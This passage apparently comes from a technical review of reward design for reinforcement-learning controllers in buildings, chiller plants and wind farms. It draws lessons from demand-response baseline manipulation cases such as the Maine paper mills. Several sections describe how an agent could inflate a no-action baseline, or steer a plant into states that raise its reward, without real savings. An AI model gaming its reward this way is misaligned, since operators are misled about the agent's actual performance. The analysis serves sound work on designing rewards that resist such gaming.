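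In *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026), a predictive controller runs the ground floor of a simulated house for a 90-day winter while the upper floor stays at its usual temperature. The last column of the table, calculated here from their figures, gives the saving that would appear if the upper floor's heating cost were the reference.

| Heating and electricity price | Apparent saving, ground floor | True saving, whole house | Apparent saving relative to upper floor |
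|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump, price varies by hour | $103 | $62 | $144 |
| Heat pump, flat price | $83 | $29 | $137 |
| Electric resistance, price varies by hour | $281 | $163 | $398 |
| Electric resistance, flat price | $230 | $79 | $381 |

Using the upper floor as the reference counts the leaked heat twice, once as a saving downstairs and once as a worse result upstairs. An agent with this reward would have reason to keep its floor as cold as the comfort limits allow. The double counting overstates the saving less with hourly prices because much of the true saving then comes from storing heat in the building when electricity is cheap.

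Field results fit this explanation. In commercial buildings, average energy savings were 27 percent when researchers controlled part of a building and 13 percent when they controlled all of it. Of the 46 papers that covered only part of a commercial building, Khabbazi and Kircher found none that explicitly corrected for heat from adjacent rooms.

On a wind farm, the error can go the other way. If turning a turbine lowers its output by 1 unit and raises the output of the turbine behind it by 3, the farm gains 2 units. But if the turbine behind is the reference, the agent's reward falls by 4.

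### Taking turns

The old controller and the agent can also alternate days running the same plant. Luo and colleagues did this in their chiller trials, but used the comparison only for evaluation.

Alternating the two controllers by day gives a fair comparison only if one controller's day does not affect the next. Suppose the agent ends its day with a storage tank 10 units emptier than it was that morning. The plant uses 10 units less that day and 10 more the next, when the old controller refills the tank. The comparison shows a gain of 20, although the plant saved nothing. Luo and colleagues dropped the data from the two hours after each handover, which is enough only if such effects fade within two hours.

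The trial also has to be long. If daily energy use still varies by 10 percent after adjustment for weather and load, the estimated saving has a standard error of about 2 percentage points after 45 days under each controller. After one week of alternating days, the standard error is about 8 points, nearly as large as the savings that Luo and colleagues measured. In the review, 46 percent of the commercial tests with a stated duration lasted less than a week.

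Another problem with using this method as a reward is that the plant has no reading under the old controller for the hour in which the agent acts. A designer could subtract the old controller's average for similar hours, but that average amounts to a simple fitted model.

Research sites can repeat some conditions. Lademann and colleagues gave both controllers the same heat demand, though not the same starting temperatures. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) tested a controller trained entirely on stored data in a wind tunnel with changing wind directions, and found that it yielded about 10 percent more power than greedy control. The controller performed about as well as a benchmark that used a calibrated wake model.

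Evidence from data centres is harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports low double-digit percentage savings in cooling against manually configured baselines, but finds that the algorithms have advanced further than the evidence from deployments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's.

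### Effects estimated from logs

*Learning When to Treat Business Processes* (Dasht Bozorgi, Dumas and colleagues, 2023) uses estimated no-action outcomes directly in the reward for an agent that learns when a lender should send a customer an additional loan offer. For each case, the lender's logs show what happened either with or without the extra offer, but not both. RealCause, a generative program trained on the logs, produced both outcomes for every stage of each case, and the reward depended on the difference between them.

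Estimating effects in this way requires four assumptions:

- every kind of case had some chance of receiving the extra offer and some chance of not receiving it;
- the logs include everything that influenced both the decision to send an offer and the result;
- the logged result is the one that the logged action produces;
- treating one case does not affect another.

A plant's logs can easily violate these assumptions. A rule-based controller may always take the same action in the same conditions, so the logs contain no alternative to compare it with. If operators start a second pump whenever they expect high demand, and the log omits their forecast, the pump will appear to cause high energy use. With a storage tank, one hour's action also affects the next hour's result. Shoush and Dumas (2023), in *Prescriptive Process Monitoring Under Resource Constraints*, account for a similar effect in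 office work by tracking whether staff are free, because an employee preparing one offer cannot prepare another.

Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues ran seven statistical tests on each of two loan logs and found no significant difference between the generated and real outcomes. But the tests can only use outcomes that occurred, so they cannot confirm the counterfactual ones. The researchers acknowledge that bias remains if the logs omit a common cause.

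Even perfect estimates would not make this reward match the lender's profit. In the main experiment, an accepted loan is worth $50 and an extra offer costs $25. If the offer would win the customer over, the agent earns 25 for sending it and −50 for not sending it. If the customer would refuse either way, the agent earns −25 for sending it and 0 for not sending it. If these are the only two cases, sending the offer maximises reward when the chance of success is above 25 percent, but it makes money only above 50 percent. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues added the extra penalties because a reward closer to profit led the agent to send unnecessary offers. Shoush and Dumas scale the reward for a successful intervention by its estimated effect, but not the penalty for a missed one, so their agent can also have reason to intervene when it has little effect.

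### How an error reaches the agent

When the designer subtracts an estimate from the measured KPI,

reward = true gain + (true no-action KPI − estimated no-action KPI).

The bracketed term is the error in the reference. If the estimate depends only on disturbances and on data from before the agent started, no policy can change the error, so the ranking of policies stays the same, as it does with an exact episode-long reference. Suppose a simulator overstates the idle plant's energy use by 30 units per step. A policy that saves 5 units per step earns a reward of 35, and one that saves 9 earns 39. The better policy still earns more, but a manager who read the reward as the energy saved would overestimate the saving by 30 units per step.

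A much smaller error can change the agent's behaviour if the estimate uses readings that the agent influences. Suppose a model predicts the old controller's energy use from the temperature of the water returning to the chillers, and each extra degree adds 4 units to the prediction. If the agent lets the water warm by 2 degrees and the plant uses 3 more units as a result, the prediction rises by 8 units, and the reward, which is predicted use minus actual use, rises by 5.

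On a wind farm, errors in the wind sensors could distort the reference. If turning a turbine made its sensor read 1 percent low, a reference based on the cube of the wind speed would fall by about 3 percent. The agent would be rewarded for that 3 percent difference even if the farm produced no extra power.

When the estimate is used in a reward, the choice of inputs can therefore matter more than accuracy. A crude model based on outdoor temperature may be safer than an accurate one that also uses readings from inside the plant. The networks of Naug and colleagues take the building's recent energy use as an input. If this input comes from a simulation of the building under the old controller, the agent can't influence it. If it comes from the agent's own building, the estimate becomes a one-step reference, and the agent has an incentive to steer the building into states where the old controller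 would do badly.

### Refitting the reference

A model fitted once goes out of date. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose efficiency over months or years as their heat exchangers foul, then recover it immediately after cleaning. Recalibrating a sensor can also shift its readings overnight. Naug and colleagues therefore refit their networks every week on a moving three-month window. In their tests, an agent without this relearning performed significantly worse over time.

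Their experiment used stored records, but in a live building they plan to update the networks with data collected under the agent. These updates can turn a no-action reference into a moving average. Suppose a building used 100 units per week under the old controller and uses 90 under the agent, and the model's predictions do not respond to the difference in settings. Each week, new data replaces one thirteenth of the old data in the window, so the estimated no-action use falls from 100 to 90 over 13 weeks. The weekly reward falls from 10 to zero over the same period and totals 70, or seven weeks of savings, however long the improvement lasts.

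A reference this slow distorts the reported saving more than the agent's incentive. With a three-month window of about 4,370 half-hour steps, updated at every step, an agent would keep about 98 percent of its incentive at a gamma of 0.99 and 77 percent at 0.999. An agent trained against a fixed model between refits would keep all of its incentive, because no training episode would include the effect of its savings on later references. But Naug and colleagues suggest relearning whenever the average reward keeps falling, and a reference that is catching up with the agent's savings can cause such a fall by itself.

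Faster refitting would make the problem worse. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026), a controller in an occupied home refits its heating model every hour, which helps it predict how the house will respond next. If the same model also supplied the no-action reference, that reference could include the controller's improvements much sooner.

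A safer approach is to switch back to the old controller at intervals and refit the reference only on data from those periods. If the agent saves 10 percent, running the old controller one day in ten costs about 1 percent of the energy bill. A three-month window would contain about nine such days, and with daily variation of 10 percent, their average would have a standard error of about 3 percent.

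### What a moving average spares the operator

A moving average is attractive to operators because it needs no model and lets the agent control every unit all the time. Lademann and colleagues report that building and validating a detailed simulator takes substantial effort, and that manufacturers often don't disclose how their components work. Changes to the plant may then require engineers to adapt the simulator and retrain the agent. Operators lose the agent's savings on any unit they leave without it, and half of the whole plant's savings if they run the agent only every other day.

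Data collected under the old controller is also less useful for training. A day at the chiller plants produced only about 300 samples, and Luo and colleagues preferred data from the agent's days because it covered a wider range of actions. The facility managers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks, so there was little time to spare.

A moving average also adjusts to equipment changes without an engineer's help. If recalibrating a sensor raises the KPI reading by 5, a reward measured against a frozen model is 5 higher at every later step. With a moving average, the extra reward soon disappears as the new readings enter the average.

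However, a level reward like the chiller agent's has the same practical advantages and doesn't require an average. To find out how much the agent saves, an operator would still need one of the no-action estimates, because once a moving average has caught up, the reward is about zero whether the agent saves 10 percent or nothing.

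## Electricity customers and firms paid against a baseline

For years, electricity companies have run demand response programs, which pay customers to use less power during an event, a few hours when power is scarce or expensive. The company measures the saving against a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used without the event. Companies usually calculate the baseline from the customer's use on recent days, so a reference meant to represent no action is in practice a moving average.

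### Averaging the highest days

*Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) describes a common baseline rule called High X of Y. The operator looks up the customer's use at the same time of day on the last Y days without an event and averages the highest X values. On weekdays PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, averages the highest 4 of 5 days. New York's operator averages the highest 5 of 10, and California's averages all 10.

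*Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules* (Ellman and Xiao, 2021) models a programme run by Con Edison, New York City's electric utility. The programme pays customers $3 for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) saved in a four-hour window, and they can choose the 5-of-10 rule for their baseline. Suppose a customer normally uses 10 kWh in the window and cuts this to 9 during an event. The table shows the effect of using one extra kWh on each of five days in the ten before the event. In the model, an extra kWh costs 2 cents with a battery, because charging wastes some energy, and about 20 cents with appliances.

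| | No extra use | Extra use, battery | Extra use, appliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (kWh) | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Use during the event (kWh) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Payment | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Cost of the extra use | 0 | $0.10 | $1 |

The customer can't be sure that an event will follow, since Con Edison advises customers to expect about three in a season of roughly 150 days. For a plain average of the last N ordinary days, with penalties for using more than the baseline, Ellman and Xiao show that one extra unit on an ordinary day is worth

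M · r / N,

where r is the payment per unit and M is the expected number of later events whose baselines include that day. If every day has the same chance p of an event and the season is long, M equals N · p / (1 − p), and the value becomes r · p / (1 − p). With p at 0.02, that is 6 cents, so inflating the baseline pays with a battery but not with appliances. If the next two days each have a 50 percent chance of an event, M is about 1. With a five-day average the extra unit is then worth about 60 cents, and running appliances pays too.

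A longer average does not protect the company. Each day has less weight in the average but affects more events, so N, the number of days averaged, cancels out of the formula.

Manipulating the baseline is profitable because ordinary days count towards it but earn no payment, like unrewarded steps in a moving average. A customer who uses more electricity on such a day pays only for the extra electricity and gets a higher baseline.

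### Models of customers who plan ahead

Ellman and Xiao compared simulated customers who could raise their use with others who could not. Both groups saved the same amount of electricity during events, but those who could raise their use got 63 percent more net benefit, and the utility paid 50 percent more for each kWh they actually saved. Even with temperature forecasts off by about 5 degrees, customers got 90 percent of the best possible benefit.

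When normal use varied widely from day to day, penalising customers who exceeded their baseline lowered the utility's cost per kWh saved from $5.20 to $4.40 if batteries were efficient, but raised it from $3.00 to $4.40 if batteries wasted more energy. Without penalties, a customer whose use is far above the baseline earns nothing by slightly cutting or inflating it, and so may do neither.

In Wang and Tang's model, customers also use more than normal on ordinary days and less on event days. During an event, they cut back only if the baseline is high enough for the payment to outweigh the lost comfort. In simulations based on one apartment's records, inflation was lowest when the operator averaged either the highest six or all seven of the last seven days. When the operator averaged every day in the window, the number of days hardly affected inflation, as the formula above predicts. Under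 the seven-day average, inflation almost disappeared when the operator paid half the retail price per kWh.

Wang and Tang also discuss an earlier infinite-horizon model from Chao and DePillis's *Incentive effects of paying demand response in wholesale electricity markets* (2013). In that model too, customers inflate their baselines, and they cut consumption during events by more than is efficient. Both effects persist under alternative baseline designs.

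Customers may inflate a baseline without knowing it. Ellman and Xiao (2019), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines*, simulated a Honolulu household with solar panels and a battery, which a planning program operated to minimize expected cost. The table gives the household's average draw from the grid between 5 and 9 p.m., with negative figures for exported power.

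| Monthly payment per kW of reduction | Ordinary days (kW) | Event days (kW) | Apparent reduction (kW) | Share due to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| $2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 66% |
| $10 | 4.8 | −1.7 | 6.4 | 73% |

The real reduction was only about 0.5 kW at the lower payment and 1.8 kW at the higher one. These figures depend on which battery schedule the household is assumed to follow without the payments. Many schedules were equally cheap in that case, and Ellman and Xiao chose one that kept evening use low.

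### California's adjustment factor

Operators often adjust a customer's average past use for current conditions, which can make the baseline easier to manipulate. In *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019) analyse a version of California's formula, in which the operator multiplies the ten-day average by the ratio of the customer's use on the day before the event to their average use on earlier days. One extra unit of use on the day before the event raises the baseline by about one unit, compared with a tenth of a unit without the adjustment. Customers typically hear about an event a day ahead, which can give them time to raise their use.

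If electricity costs 12 cents per kWh and the payment is 5 cents per kWh, the customer gains most by using electricity as if it cost 7 cents on a day that affects the baseline. With the demand curve in Muthirayan and colleagues' numerical example, this inflates the baseline by at least 13 percent of normal use. They describe California's actual adjustment factor as a morning adjustment, which would give the customer reason to use more that morning. An agent could similarly inflate a no-action estimate if a designer scaled it by the plant's own latest readings.

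### Paper mills in New England

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) pursued several cases over a programme run by New England's grid operator. Chen and Kleit explain in *Money for Nothing* (2016) that in 2007 the baseline was a customer's average use over the last ten days without an event, however long ago those days were. A customer who offered reductions at a low price on most days could therefore keep, for almost the whole year, a baseline set on a few summer days of high use. Some customers with their own generators also ran them less on the days that set the baseline, so they drew more from the grid.

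FERC accused Rumford Paper Company, which ran a mill in Maine, of fraud. According to the Press Herald, FERC alleged that consultants advised the mill to generate less of its own power for five days to create an "artificially high" baseline that benefited the mill for six months. If the mill was paid every weekday, an extra unit of demand on each of those five days would have raised its payment on about 125 days.

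FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012) proposed a $13.25 million penalty against Rumford Paper Company. Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013) reports that Rumford settled for a $10 million penalty plus repayment of $2.84 million in profits. Because Rumford was bankrupt, FERC's enforcement staff accepted a total of $3.04 million, $200,000 more than the profits it owed.

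In its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), FERC found that a second Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, had manipulated the market. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) lists penalties of $5 million for Lincoln, $7.5 million for the consultancy Competitive Energy Services and $1.25 million for its managing member, Richard Silkman. Lincoln also had to repay about $379,000, and the consultancy about $167,000.

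According to Turkel, the consultancy denied breaking any rule and pointed out that the commission had ended the programme after finding a design flaw. FERC asked a federal court to enforce its orders against the consultancy and Silkman, and the court later ruled that FERC had not brought the case too late.

### Baselines around Philadelphia

Chen and Kleit examined the records of 71 customers around Philadelphia from January 2010 to August 2011. The customers' average baseline rose 15 percent, while the area's peak load rose only 1 to 2 percent. Many small customers left during the first winter, which may explain part of the rise in the average baseline.

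Comparing each customer with itself avoids that problem. In this comparison, a thousand more hours of paid participation was associated with a baseline about 0.9 megawatts higher, roughly 8 percent of the average. Chen and Kleit had no data on electricity use outside events, so they could not observe whether customers had deliberately used more on ordinary days.

Customers can also gain by choosing when to be paid. In one of Chen and Kleit's examples, a factory uses 100 megawatts on Mondays and Tuesdays and 60 on the other weekdays. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline stays at 100 and it is paid for a 40-megawatt reduction without changing its usage. An agent that could decide when its reward applied could do the same.

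The records are consistent with this kind of behaviour. After hot weather had raised their baselines, experienced customers were more likely to offer reductions on cooler, low-price days, while inexperienced customers were less likely to. Chen and Kleit estimate the change at about 500 paid hours using one statistical model, but the coefficients of their other models imply only 12 to 15 hours.

Some payments result from chance rather than strategy. In *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response*, Zhou, Balandat and colleagues (2017) use Californian household data to show that companies can be paid for "virtual reductions", which come from errors in the baseline. A more accurate baseline made these reductions smaller.

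### Piece rates and waste gas

Workers sometimes hold back when they expect good results to lead to harder targets. Donald Roy, a sociologist who worked as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945, reported that operators limited their output on easy jobs to earn about $1.25 an hour because they expected managers to cut the rate for any job that paid more. Roy observed only one shop, but the Chilean salespeople studied by Bojilov and colleagues also sold less when their goals followed past sales more closely. Both groups also had a reason to avoid effort itself, which an agent may lack.

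A firm can still manipulate a counterfactual baseline if it controls the starting point. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when chemical plants make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, plants could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 that they would otherwise have released. If a plant produces 100 tonnes of HFC-23 and destroys it all, the no-action reference is 100 tonnes, and the plant earns credit for that amount. If it runs the process less carefully and produces 150 tonnes, it earns credit for 150, although it releases no HFC-23 in either case.

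Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that Russian plants increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for producing more. A one-step no-action reference creates the same incentive in the overflowing tank example. An episode-long reference would have set the baseline at the amount of waste gas the plants would have produced without the credits.

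### Remedies and the rewards they suggest

Muthirayan and colleagues propose that customers report their own baselines. When an event occurs, the operator calls on a random selection of them and pays those customers for using less than they reported. The others pay a penalty if their use differs from their report. In the model, the expected inflation is

(d + lambda) · p · r / (1 − p),

where d measures how strongly the customer's use responds to price, p is the chance of being called, r is the payment per unit, and lambda is smaller when the penalty is harsher. With p at 0.1, inflation in their numerical example is 2 to 3 percent of normal use, compared with at least 13 percent under the Californian formula. The drawback is that the operator has to recruit ten times as many customers as it needs for each event. A contract proposed by Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso (2018), in *Limiting gaming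 opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs*, also relies on random calls, and customers report truthfully only as the chance of a call approaches zero.

A plant operator could copy this scheme by having the agent forecast the KPI under the old controller, returning control to the old controller at random times, and penalising the agent's forecast errors at those times. But the operator would want the agent in charge most of the time, which means a high p, and raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the inflation in the formula by 81. Refitting a separate model on data from periods under the old controller would be simpler.

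Control groups can supply a baseline that customers do not influence, but Muthirayan and colleagues warn that customers regain influence if the operator adjusts the baseline using their own recent consumption. In *Incentivizing Demand Response Using Auctions*, Chen and Zhu compare Taiwanese steel producers' winning and losing bids near the cut-off and show that ignoring strategic bidding overstates the reductions in electricity use.

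Chao and DePillis suggest giving each customer a fixed share of a baseline calculated for a whole group. If 100 similar customers each receive 1 percent of the total, an extra unit of use raises a customer's baseline by a hundredth as much as it would if the baseline were calculated from that customer's use alone. For an agent, the equivalent reference would be an average over many similar plants. If one agent runs all the plants and learns from their combined reward, this no longer protects against the agent raising its own baseline.

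An operator can also fix the baseline in advance, using records from before customers knew about the programme. Rumford's baseline lasted for months, but the mill could influence it before it was set. In a reward, a fixed baseline would be a constant, like the KPI's starting value, and would not remove the effects of weather.

Astier and Léautier, in *Demand Response*, show that a rebate giving customers no reason to misreport is equivalent to charging them the wholesale price for their peak consumption. The corresponding reward for an agent is a level reward that weights energy use by its current price.

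### What a trained agent would have to discover

The mills and their consultants could read the baseline rule and plan around it. The battery program in Honolulu had the formula in its objective and calculated the best response. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover the benefit by trial and error, and will do so only if it takes rewards far enough in the future into account.

If the baseline in the Con Edison example is a plain ten-day average, an extra kWh on an ordinary day is worth 6 cents to a customer who does not discount future payments. For an agent that acts every hour with a gamma of 0.99, it is worth about 2 cents, roughly the cost of the energy the battery wastes. If the agent acts every five minutes with the same gamma, the extra kWh is worth less than a twentieth of a cent, so the agent has no reason to inflate the baseline.

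But a short horizon does not always prevent manipulation. In a January test week with a three-day baseline, Ellman and Xiao's battery program still achieved 87 percent of the best plan's apparent reduction with a horizon of only two days.

The agent also has to try the extra use and connect it with a later payment. Each extra kWh costs 2 cents at once and raises the payment by 30 cents if an event follows within the next ten ordinary days. With three events in a season, an agent learning on a real building would have few chances to learn this connection. In a simulator, it could practise on thousands of seasons before anyone installed it.
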